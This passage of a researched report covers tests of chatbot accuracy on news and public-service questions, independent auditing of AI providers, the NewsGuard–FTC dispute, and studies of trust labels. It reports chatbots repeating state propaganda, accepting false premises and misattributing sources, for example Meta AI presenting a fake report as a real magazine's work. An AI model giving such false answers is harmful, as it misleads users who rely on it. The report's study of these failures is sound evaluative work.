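Whether the chatbots got worse overall depends on how bad a false answer is compared with no answer. If a correct answer scores 1 point, no answer scores 0, and a false answer loses *k* points, the average score changed from 0.51 − 0.18*k* to 0.65 − 0.35*k*. The 2025 chatbots score lower only if *k* is above about 0.8. Most people would probably set *k* higher than that for political propaganda.

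NewsGuard blames web search, which lets chatbots draw on pages that Russian influence operations have planted. Chatbots can also repeat false claims from respectable sites. In June 2025, NewsGuard traced one false claim, that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran, to coverage in outlets including The Telegraph, a British newspaper that NewsGuard rates as generally reliable.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the biggest news test of 2025. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected the answers in late May and early June. The broadcasters asked over 3,000 questions, including local ones, but the main percentages come from 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

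Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of those answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracies at 20% and missing context at 14%. Many of the flagged answers had the facts right but a bad or missing link, so the 45% is not an error rate, although newspapers and campaigners often quote it as one.

Gemini also accounts for much of the total. It had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%. The four assistants differed little on accuracy alone, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

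The errors often involved outdated information. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was the current pope, weeks after his death. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, a figure that had kept changing as reports came in.

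### Chatbots against search engines

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots' answers with what people would have found by searching the web themselves, which none of the tests above did. NPR (the American public broadcaster) and NewsGuard wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access. NPR also collected the AI summaries that three of the search engines place above their links.

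One story was about a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled in June. Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so NPR asked chatbots the leading question of why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. Every chatbot NPR reports asking rejected the premise, as did Google's AI summary.

On average, the chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. To count as a correction, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. NPR called an answer a complete failure if it did none of these, and "muddled" if it did only some.

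NPR counted only complete failures when it compared chatbots with search. A page of search results failed if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often. The measure is lenient for both search engines and chatbots. A page with nine false links and one good one would pass, even though a reader might click on any of them. Meta AI presented a fake report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as the work of a real magazine, and only in the sixth paragraph added that it could find no official confirmation. This answer was muddled rather than a complete failure, so it did not count against chatbots.

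Google's summaries usually corrected the false story, Microsoft Bing's usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on at most 14 summaries.

### Same-day news in six languages

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested whether chatbots could answer questions about stories published within about the previous day. This is the Stanford study with both the highest and the lowest error rates. From 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers collected each day's stories from six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). A model turned the stories into 150 questions a day, each with five possible answers. Six chatbots with web search answered all 2,100 questions.

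Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0%. The top scores in earlier tests of this kind, which used different questions, were roughly 70% to 80%.

The models' exact ranking deserves less weight than the general level of their scores. Gemini 3 Flash came first, but it also wrote the questions, which may have suited it. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from collecting its pages without permission. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the researchers' own summary, Grok cited a BBC page in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. Some of the gap in scores may therefore reflect which companies respect the BBC's restrictions. The researchers also identify the models by their API names, so the scores may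 not match those of the chat apps.

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where accuracy averaged 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. The chatbots could read Hindi well, but their searches often missed the Hindi article and found an English page on the same subject. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. The test may exaggerate this preference for English because the researchers sent every query from servers in the United States.

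One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The chatbot answered 10%, based on an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%. The researchers marked this wrong because their answer key came from a BBC Hindi article that gave 7%. The industry figure might be as good as the BBC's, or be based on a different way of counting sailors. Answers from a related source with different facts made up 32.7% of all errors in the study, and some may have been true.

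Failure to find relevant material accounted for another 38.8%. When the chatbots did find the right article, they almost always took the right answer from it. Providers that want better answers about the news would therefore probably gain more from improving their search tools than their models.

### UK public services

CitizenQuery-UK, the benchmark that revealed the maternity grant error, covers a different kind of question. It contains 22,066 questions, but Majithia and colleagues put only 7,355 of them to most of the 11 models they tested, and 500 to each of four OpenAI models.

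The average scores ran from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. These are not shares of correct answers. For each answer, the judge model calculated two figures:

*precision = claims that the answer key supports ÷ all claims in the answer*

*recall = claims that the answer key supports ÷ facts in the answer key (at most 1)*

The score combines them the way the F1 measure for citations does. A true statement missing from the key lowers precision as much as a false one.

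For most models, the typical answer scored much higher than the average. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored at least 0.96, but its average was only 0.81, roughly what it would be if one answer in six scored zero and the rest scored 0.96. One incorrect answer, from Llama 3.1 8B, was that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. The Open Data Institute says this error could cause a parent needless stress and expense. The models rarely declined to answer. Kimi K2 did so most often, on 1.4% of questions.

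The scoring may have been too lenient. On average, Claude's answers contained about 17 more claims than the answer key, yet based on its score, the AI judge found support in the key for over three-quarters of what it wrote. Reviewers who checked 100 samples thought the automatic marking agreed well with their own. But the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also one of the 11 tested.

Majithia and colleagues repeated the test with three sample answers in the prompt. Five of the six models that then made fewer claims scored lower, and four of the five that made more claims scored higher. The changes were mostly small, but they are a reason to measure accuracy again after telling a chatbot to be brief.

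### Why the error rates differ

| Test | Date | Questions | Systems | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Columbia Journalism Review** | Published March 2025 | 200 excerpts from news articles | 8 AI search tools | ChatGPT Search completely wrong on 57%, Perplexity wrong on 37% |
| **EBU** | May–June 2025 | 30 shared news questions | 4 assistants | 45% of answers had a significant problem; 20% had one with accuracy |
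| **NewsGuard** | August 2025 | 10 false claims, each put in three ways | 10 chatbots | 35% of answers repeated the claim |
| **Suzgun and colleagues** | February 2026 | 2,100 multiple-choice questions on the day's news | 6 chatbots | 4% to 31% wrong |
| **Majithia and colleagues** | Published February 2026 | 500 or 7,355 questions on UK public services | 11 models | Average scores of 0.75 to 0.87 out of 1 |
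| **NPR** | July 2026 | 30 questions about 15 false stories | 6 chatbots, 4 search engines | Chatbots corrected about three-quarters |

The wording of a question can affect accuracy more than the choice of chatbot. Suzgun and colleagues took their US and Canadian questions from four days and made one detail in each false, for example by crediting a statement to the wrong person. Four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. With the false details, Grok 4 scored 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 46% and GPT-5 19%.

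Noticing a false detail did not guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok pointed out 59% but answered more of the questions correctly, because its searches often found the true facts anyway.

People do misremember names and mix up events, so questions containing such mistakes are a fair test of a weakness. But nobody outside the companies knows how often users ask them. NewsGuard's 35% has the same limitation, because all its prompts are about false claims in circulation.

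Chatbots score higher on multiple-choice questions than when they have to write their own answers, which is how people normally use them. On one day in April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked chatbots the same questions with and without five answer options. Without the options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average, and by 11 to 13 for the best systems. A chatbot that scores 95% with options might therefore score about 83% without them.

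Accuracy also varies widely by language, and it is not always highest in English. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reports that chatbots repeated a false claim or gave no answer more than half the time in Russian and Chinese. In a separate NewsGuard test, chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin.

But in a test by the newspaper Les Echos, Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, repeated false information about France 58% of the time in English and 31% in French (Euronews, 2025). One explanation is that chatbots do best in the language with the most reliable coverage of a subject. NPR's test was entirely in English, so it provides little evidence of how the same chatbots handle Russian propaganda when users ask in Russian.

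Web search helps models with recent facts but can also introduce falsehoods. When Suzgun and colleagues switched it off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Random guessing would have scored 20%, so the models could still work out some answers from what they already knew. NewsGuard's prompts are a harder test of search because false pages on their subjects may outnumber accurate ones. Majithia and colleagues apparently tested models without search, so a finished service might score differently.

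Accuracy also varies by model. In the Stanford test, GPT-4o mini made about twice as many errors as GPT-5. A headline about "ChatGPT" could refer to either, and newer models have since replaced both.

### Which comparisons over time are valid

The best evidence of a trend comes from the BBC, which tested the same four assistants in December 2024 and again in the EBU study. BBC journalists found a significant problem in 51% of 362 answers in the earlier round and 37% of 237 in the later one. The margin of error on that change is about eight percentage points, so the improvement is probably real. The EBU study's overall figure of 45% is not comparable with the BBC's earlier 51%, because most of the EBU answers came from other countries and languages.

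The BBC's figure for accuracy alone fell from 31% to 25%, but the margin of error on that change is about seven points, so it could be due to chance. The BBC had also switched from paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity to free ones. This would make the improvement more impressive if free versions were worse, but the Tow Center's results suggest that paid versions do not always give better answers.

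NewsGuard's figures are harder to read as a trend because each round uses only ten false claims, and the claims are new each time. In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time. The rate was 35% in August, and that one-month rise was almost as large as the rise over the whole year from August 2024. The later rate of just over 28%, in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), falls between the July and August figures, so it doesn't show that chatbots had improved. NewsGuard ran another round in May 2026, but its public page for that round leaves out the rate, and readers have to request the full report.

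The scores for individual chatbots are even less reliable, because each chatbot was tested on only 30 prompts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude had the lowest rate of false answers in August 2025, at 10%, followed by Gemini at 16.67%. Those rates amount to three false answers for Claude and five for Gemini.

Chatbots corrected about three-quarters of false claims in both NewsGuard's July 2025 round and NPR's July 2026 test. The similarity means little because the methods differed. NPR left out the prompts that imitate propagandists, which should have made its test easier, but it also did not count muddled answers as corrections.

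The Next Web writes that the Tow Center's numbers "have not improved", but it cites a different study, of four chatbots and election news. That study did not ask the chatbots to identify articles, so it cannot show whether they have become better at doing so. Nobody appears to have repeated the EBU study in full either, although the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Full Fact plans a series of reports from its benchmark, which could show changes over time more reliably if it keeps some of the questions the same.

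### Testers' interests and companies' replies

Several of these testers have something to gain from bad results. The EBU's members compete with chatbots for audiences, want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, and are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. Their staff also judged how the assistants had treated their own employers' stories, which may have made them strict about attribution. The report prints many of the faulty answers, so readers can see that errors like the one about the pope do not depend on a journalist's opinion. A publisher's point of view could have affected the sourcing figure more.

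NewsGuard sells data that AI companies can use to train models and build safeguards, so it profits if they worry about false claims. For the first year of its audits, it left the chatbots' names out of the published results, which it says was to encourage the companies to cooperate. In June 2025 it offered a version with the names to people who worked at AI companies. It first named the chatbots publicly that September, when it published the August results.

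NPR is a publisher too, and took part in the EBU study. But it found that chatbots did better than search engines, which is more convincing because a publisher would not be expected to want that result. NPR's staff also marked the answers themselves, although they relied on NewsGuard's fact checks.

The companies have mostly replied by objecting to the method or promising to improve. They did not immediately respond when Euronews asked about NewsGuard's August 2025 results. Mistral had answered the Les Echos test by pointing to differences between assistants with and without web search. Microsoft told NPR that its AI answers draw on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. The questions NPR reported to Microsoft as failures no longer produce an AI summary.

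Google disputed NPR's marking, arguing that many of the "failed" answers included useful context and links. That is a weak defence of an answer that presents a false story as true and leaves the reader to find out that it is false. Google also said that questions like NPR's are rare. This is a better objection, because failures on rare questions affect fewer people. Google could support it by publishing how often users ask about false stories and how often its summaries get those questions wrong.

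## What keeps auditors independent and makes providers act?

OpenAI will choose and pay the firm that audits ChatGPT under the DSA. The fee can't depend on the result, but the firm may want to be hired again the following year, and a provider that prefers an easy audit can look for a firm with a reputation for leniency. These incentives can affect the findings without anyone proposing anything dishonest. An auditor can test a little less, or accept the company's explanation of a bad result, and each decision may look reasonable on its own.

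### An experiment with factory auditors

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants and reports to the state regulator.

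The system's rules already included safeguards. Auditors needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

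The researchers put a random half of 473 factories under new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

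Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. The new rules cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives, not simply from finding more honest auditors.

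The factories changed their behaviour too. About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, which fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because a factory could bribe whichever auditor it got if there were no re-checks, and auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy improved the second year's reports.

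### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest carries over most directly to AI audits because it depends on who hires the auditor, not on what the auditor measures. It also appears in finance, where Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

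Measurement is a bigger obstacle. Unlike a factory's emissions, a chatbot's wrong answers have no legal limit. Its answers can also change between visits, whereas two teams measuring emissions with the same equipment should get similar readings a few days apart. Re-checkers could deal with the changing answers by marking stored copies of the ones the auditor marked. That would expose careless or invented scores, but not an auditor who had asked only easy questions. To catch that, the re-checkers would have to write some questions of their own.

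Random assignment also works better when there are many audit firms. The experiment's first year involved 42. If only three firms could audit ChatGPT, random assignment would still prevent OpenAI from dismissing one for a bad report, but OpenAI could stay on good terms with all three.

The fall in pollution is weaker evidence about AI audits than the rise in honest reporting, because Gujarat's regulator regularly penalised factories, with measures ranging from warning letters to cutting off the electricity. A truthful report about a chatbot would put less pressure on the provider if no comparable penalty followed.

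### Six safeguards

Paying auditors from a pool is the proposal closest to what worked in Gujarat. Providers could pay a levy, and a regulator or independent board could appoint auditors and pay them a fixed price from it. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular scheme but call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. The price would have to cover the work, since a low flat fee gives auditors a reason to skimp. A pool also gives power to whoever controls it, which matters when an auditor's findings embarrass a government.

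Disclosing financial interests is much cheaper, and Brundage and colleagues want to make it mandatory. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report but does not remove the conflict of interest. In Gujarat, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, but the system continued.

A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between an AI company and a firm that audits it. Without one, an auditor might go easy on a future employer, or a former employee might judge a system they helped to build. Brundage and colleagues would apply the wait to moves in both directions. Because the wait shrinks an already small supply of experts, it would be sensible to restrict people from auditing their former employer but let them audit its rivals.

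Accreditation would help customers identify competent auditors, which is hard in a new field. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates at several levels, with endorsements for specialist skills. But Gujarat's auditors had certificates too, and many still filed false reports, so accreditation does little unless somebody checks the accredited auditors' work.

This is an argument for a public body that audits the auditors. Brundage and colleagues would model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. The AI body could withdraw auditors' accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Such a body is probably the most valuable of these safeguards, provided that it repeats part of each audit it inspects. Gujarat's regulator could already strike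 auditors off before the experiment, but it lacked the independent measurements it needed to identify which ones deserved it.

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), Manheim and colleagues argue for a permanent standards board that would keep revising audit methods. They say that simply publishing more standards can do harm, because inconsistent standards multiply and AI soon outgrows them. A board could also fill a gap in the DSA by setting its own measures of accuracy, so that auditors didn't have to start from the provider's benchmarks. The main danger is that AI companies, which employ many of the people who understand these systems, could dominate the board. Nobody has yet tried such a board for chatbots, so the argument for it rests on reasoning and on experience in other industries.

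### Would compulsory audits become a formality?

Critics of compulsory auditing expect companies to buy the cheapest report that satisfies the law. Raji and colleagues see this risk in audits of companies' environmental and social records, where vague criteria can turn certificates into "cheap talk". A company can also use a sound audit method to distract people from other problems. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed to be 100% accurate for every demographic group under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the legal challenges over where Clearview got its photographs. A chatbot provider could similarly use a good result on election questions to reassure people who want medical advice.

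Gujarat's experience is good evidence against the claim that compulsory audits inevitably become worthless. Its old system was close to what the critics describe. The regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review, and factories went to court to have the audits abolished, complaining that the regulator never followed up on them. The reports became far more truthful after researchers changed how auditors got their work and their pay.

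An honest auditor that doesn't depend on providers for its fees can still check the wrong thing. NIST, which had no such dependence, tested facial recognition products for years without measuring how their errors differed between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues report that it therefore overlooked that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

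Brundage and colleagues would reduce this risk by letting auditors choose their own measures and widen an audit when new problems appear. This would make audits harder to compare. An audit regime could give every provider the same core test and reserve part of the auditor's time for following up complaints and odd results.

### What should follow a bad result

Raji and colleagues warn that companies can ignore an audit, and they treat the steps that follow an audit as part of its design. For example, if an auditor found that ChatGPT gives people in Ireland the British rule in 12% of its answers about benefits, the provider could ignore the finding.

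The auditor has to publish the finding in enough detail for outsiders to understand it, including the kinds of question the service got wrong. Before publication, the provider should get a chance to correct factual mistakes, but not to negotiate the conclusion. The provider then has to publicly accept the finding or explain why it is wrong. The DSA requires a reply within a month. A useful reply would include a date for the repair and the error rate the provider expects to reach, because the auditor can't check whether the provider has kept a promise to "improve localisation".

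A retest should use new questions on the same subject, so that a provider can't pass by correcting only the published examples. It also needs enough questions to detect an improvement. With 300 random questions in each round, a fall in the error rate from 12% to 6% would exceed the margin of error, which is about 4.6 percentage points. With 100 questions the margin would be 7.9 points, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the repair had worked.

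If the service fails again, the regulator needs options between a warning and an enormous fine. It could require a notice on answers about Irish benefits, or stop the chatbot from answering those questions until it passes. Government customers can also refuse to buy the service. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public contracts, especially for high-stakes uses such as health.

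People harmed by the answers also need somewhere to complain. Article 53 of the DSA lets users complain to their national regulator, but only about a suspected breach of the law, and a wrong answer is not a breach in itself. Many users will also never discover the error. Once an auditor has confirmed a systematic fault, the provider could search its stored conversations and alert the people who received the wrong answer, much as a carmaker contacts owners about a defect. Because these conversations are private, the provider should automate the search and send the warning inside the chat, without giving the auditor a list of names.

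### Who pays when the answer was wrong?

Someone who loses money because of a wrong answer will find it hard to get it back. Article 54 of the DSA allows claims for damage, but only if the provider broke the DSA. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as a missed benefit. People with such losses would have to rely on national consumer or contract law.

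An audit could strengthen a legal claim against a provider for a loss its service caused, because the provider can't plausibly say it didn't know about a fault that an auditor had reported to it. An audit could also weaken the claim if a court treated a positive report as proof that the provider had been careful. The court should at least ask whether the auditor had tested the service on the kind of question that led to the loss.

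The auditor's liability is difficult to set. An auditor who risks nothing by approving a bad service has less reason to look closely. But if auditors had to pay for every wrong answer a service gave after a positive report, few would take the work, and those who did would qualify their conclusions so heavily that nobody could use them. Holding auditors liable for failing to follow professional standards would be fairer. Brundage and colleagues set a similar condition for safe harbors, and want to avoid cases where nobody is liable.

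Auditors also need protection from companies that dislike their findings. Consortium News, a left-leaning website, sued NewsGuard for defamation in 2023 after receiving low reliability ratings. According to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a later dispute, a federal court in New York dismissed the suit because the ratings were protected editorial opinion. The ruling is reassuring for journalists and researchers in the United States, but a firm that certifies a chatbot against a fixed standard may have less protection because its conclusion looks more like a statement of fact.

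Insurers might come to support strict auditors, because an insurer that has to pay for a chatbot's mistakes wants to know about them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule on insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require explicit AI cover in public contracts. The effect on everyday accuracy would probably be small, because insurers care about errors that lead to claims, and a wrong answer about a benefit rarely leads to one.

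### When an audit expires

A change to the service can make an audit out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. For a finding about ChatGPT's answers on benefits, auditors might list the model, the search tool, the countries and the dates of the test. The finding would lapse if the model were replaced. A finding about how the company handles complaints could still hold with a new model, because that part of the business changes more slowly.

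They would combine occasional deep audits with extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and with continuous automated checks. An automated accuracy check could send the service 200 secret questions each week. If the last full audit found 90% accuracy, the weekly score would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The check would miss a small decline but would nearly always detect a fall to 80%, which could trigger a new audit.

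If audit findings expire automatically with each update, an accuracy finding might be valid for only a few weeks of the year, because companies update chatbots so often. A provider would then have a reason to delay improvements to keep a good result, or to rush out a new version to escape a bad one. One way to prevent the latter is to keep a bad finding in force until a retest shows that the fault is gone.

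### Pressure from governments

An auditor that is independent of AI companies can still come into conflict with the government. NewsGuard has been in conflict with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, for more than a year. The dispute concerns NewsGuard's older business of rating news sites, not its chatbot tests. NewsGuard scores sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, including whether they correct errors and disclose their owners, and advertisers use the scores to avoid unreliable sites.

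Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote in November 2024 that NewsGuard had led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and that May the FTC demanded NewsGuard documents going back to 2018. NewsGuard handed over 41,183 pages but sued in February 2026, alleging retaliation for constitutionally protected journalism. The company denies political bias and points out that it rates Fox News higher than the liberal MSNBC.

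Ferguson's March 2026 ruling, *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, gives the FTC's reasons. The agency was investigating whether advertisers and advertising agencies had illegally agreed to use shared lists of unsuitable publishers. It had 16 other demands outstanding, some of them to organisations that do not rate news, and NewsGuard had not claimed that the investigation changed what it published. These points are reasonable, although Ferguson was ruling on a complaint that cited his own remarks as evidence. NewsGuard said its legal costs had exceeded 28% of its revenue from the services under investigation.

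The FTC had meanwhile begun to restrict NewsGuard's customers. In September 2025 it approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on condition that the new company would not use such ratings to direct clients' spending. In April 2026 it reached settlements with three more groups. The settlement with WPP's media business, FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), bars the company for ten years from choosing where to place US advertisements based on views about the accuracy of news or journalistic standards set by a third party. An advertiser can still expressly ask for such ratings. WPP admitted no wrongdoing. The FTC later reached a similar settlement with Havas, which it describes as the last of the six big agencies, and a court has approved that settlement.

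Competition authorities have good reason to stop rival agencies from agreeing on which publishers to boycott, even if the ratings behind the boycott are accurate. But the WPP order also prevents the company from deciding by itself, without a client's instruction, to rely on an outside assessment of accuracy.

Days after those three settlements, the FTC withdrew its demand for documents, telling the court it no longer needed them. Judge Dabney Friedrich then denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction, which would have restrained the FTC while the case continued. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* quotes a NewsGuard lawyer as saying the judge found no proof of irreparable harm. NewsGuard may ask again, and the denial does not settle whether the FTC retaliated.

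NewsGuard appealed, and by early October 2026 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington had questioned its lawyer about what harm the FTC had caused (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December, so the retaliation claim is undecided. The document demand is gone, but the limits on the advertising agencies remain.

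Other organisations have fought similar demands. Media Matters, a nonprofit that monitors the media, won an injunction against one such demand in August 2025. The same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the injunction that October (*Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission, et al*, 2025). The Global Disinformation Index, a British service that rates news sites, is also suing the FTC, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

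A government could put more direct pressure on an official auditor of chatbots. The FTC neither funds nor licenses NewsGuard, but a government that ran the payment pool or approved the accreditation rules could control an AI auditor's funding or accreditation. It might use that power against a firm that marked a chatbot down for repeating an official falsehood. Setting funding several years ahead would make this harder, as would letting auditors challenge a loss of accreditation in court before it takes effect.

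## Do audit results help people rely on AI to the right degree?

The woman who asked about the maternity grant could have caught the mistake by looking up the rule, but people who look up every rule have little need for a chatbot. An auditor can test thousands of answers once and publish the results for everyone. The argument is that people who believe the auditor will rely more on accurate services and less on inaccurate ones, without having to check as much themselves.

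A certification label is the simplest way to pass on an audit's result, and several experiments have found that labels make people trust AI more. This is only limited evidence that audits help people rely on AI to the right degree, which would require trust to rise for good services and fall for bad ones.

### More trust and better-calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how good a system is. A label that raised trust in bad chatbots as much as in good ones would not improve calibration. To measure calibration, researchers have to show people systems of different quality, or a mixture of right and wrong answers, and see whether people rely more on the better systems or the right answers.

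An audit might help people choose a better service or spot wrong answers from the one they already use. The Los Angeles caseworkers often accepted their chatbot's wrong suggestions, and a seal of approval would not have shown them which ones were wrong. If the seal had raised their acceptance rate by five percentage points for right and wrong suggestions alike, they would have done better on questions where the chatbot was right and worse where it was wrong.

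### Certification labels

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 Swiss adults to imagine an AI system making a decision or recommendation for them. Each person picked one high-stakes case, such as a medical diagnosis or a loan application, and one low-stakes case, such as music or route planning. They rated their trust in each system from 0 to 100, read about a certification label, and then rated the same systems again as if each had earned the label.

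Average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes cases and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by about eight and five points, respectively. Everyone read about the label between the two ratings, and no comparison group rated the systems twice without reading about it. Some of the rise may therefore come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

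The label was a real one, the Digital Trust Label from the Swiss Digital Initiative, a nonprofit foundation. Its 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. The example given for reliability is about keeping the service running, not giving correct answers. Yet 71% of the participants said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision or recommendation if the AI had a label. This is risky, because a chatbot could encrypt users' data and stay online but still give out Scotland's old benefit rules.

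Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people, one of whom wanted a criterion for how often the AI had been right. Others warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

A "trustworthy AI" label had larger effects in three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). In the first, 128 volunteers read about a fictional AI system that screens job applications, and half saw the label. On seven-point scales, the label raised people's belief in the system's competence by 0.95 points, their sense that it was honest and well-meaning by 0.84, and their intention to use such systems by 1.10.

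The second experiment, with 232 volunteers, found effects about twice as large. It also tested a longer label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI but contained no test results. This label raised belief in the system's competence by 0.55 points more than the simple label did. People trusted the system more because the label was longer, which is a concern if labels are meant to improve calibration.

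The third experiment is the most reliable because its 846 participants were broadly representative of the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. The label raised the two kinds of trust by about 0.8 to 1 point and intended use by about 0.6 to 0.7 points. Participants judged either high-stakes systems, which decide on job and degree applications, or low-stakes ones, which recommend music and television series, and the label's effect did not differ significantly between the two. Participants were told when a system had not received the label, so the gap between labelled and unlabelled systems may reflect suspicion of uncertified systems as well as extra trust in certified ones.

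By contrast, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), an online study whose plans were registered before data collection, found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system. Trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, even though they understood these the least.

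Who issues a certification may help explain why the studies disagree. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had checked the certified system against criteria from a European Commission expert group, which sounds authoritative. Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees wanted the auditor to have no financial ties to the company. Independence may therefore affect whether users believe an audit as well as whether the audit is accurate. But people's trust in an issuer can be higher or lower than it deserves. Americans disagree about NewsGuard, so a seal from a similar organisation might reassure some users and put off others, regardless of the chatbot's quality.

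None of these studies could properly test calibration. The AI systems were imaginary, so they had no actual accuracy to compare with people's trust, and a label would presumably have had the same effect on a terrible system. The studies also relied on what people said rather than observing their behaviour. Scharowski and colleagues cite a proposal that people behave in real life much as they do in imagined scenarios, but their participants never received an answer that they could accept, reject or check. Someone who rates a chatbot 58 out of 100 instead of 49 might still look up every answer about money.

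### Grades and missing labels

Grades are more promising than pass labels because a low grade can reduce trust. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, first without any label and then with one of three grades for privacy and data security. Trust rose with the grade, and participants trusted products with the middle grade about as much as they had before seeing a label.

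*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), a follow-up with 100 people, used a traffic-light label for overall trustworthiness and made the products look more like those in real advertisements. Better grades raised trust, intended use and how much money people thought a product was worth, but not their opinion of the brand. Again, people rated products without a label about the same as those with a middle grade.

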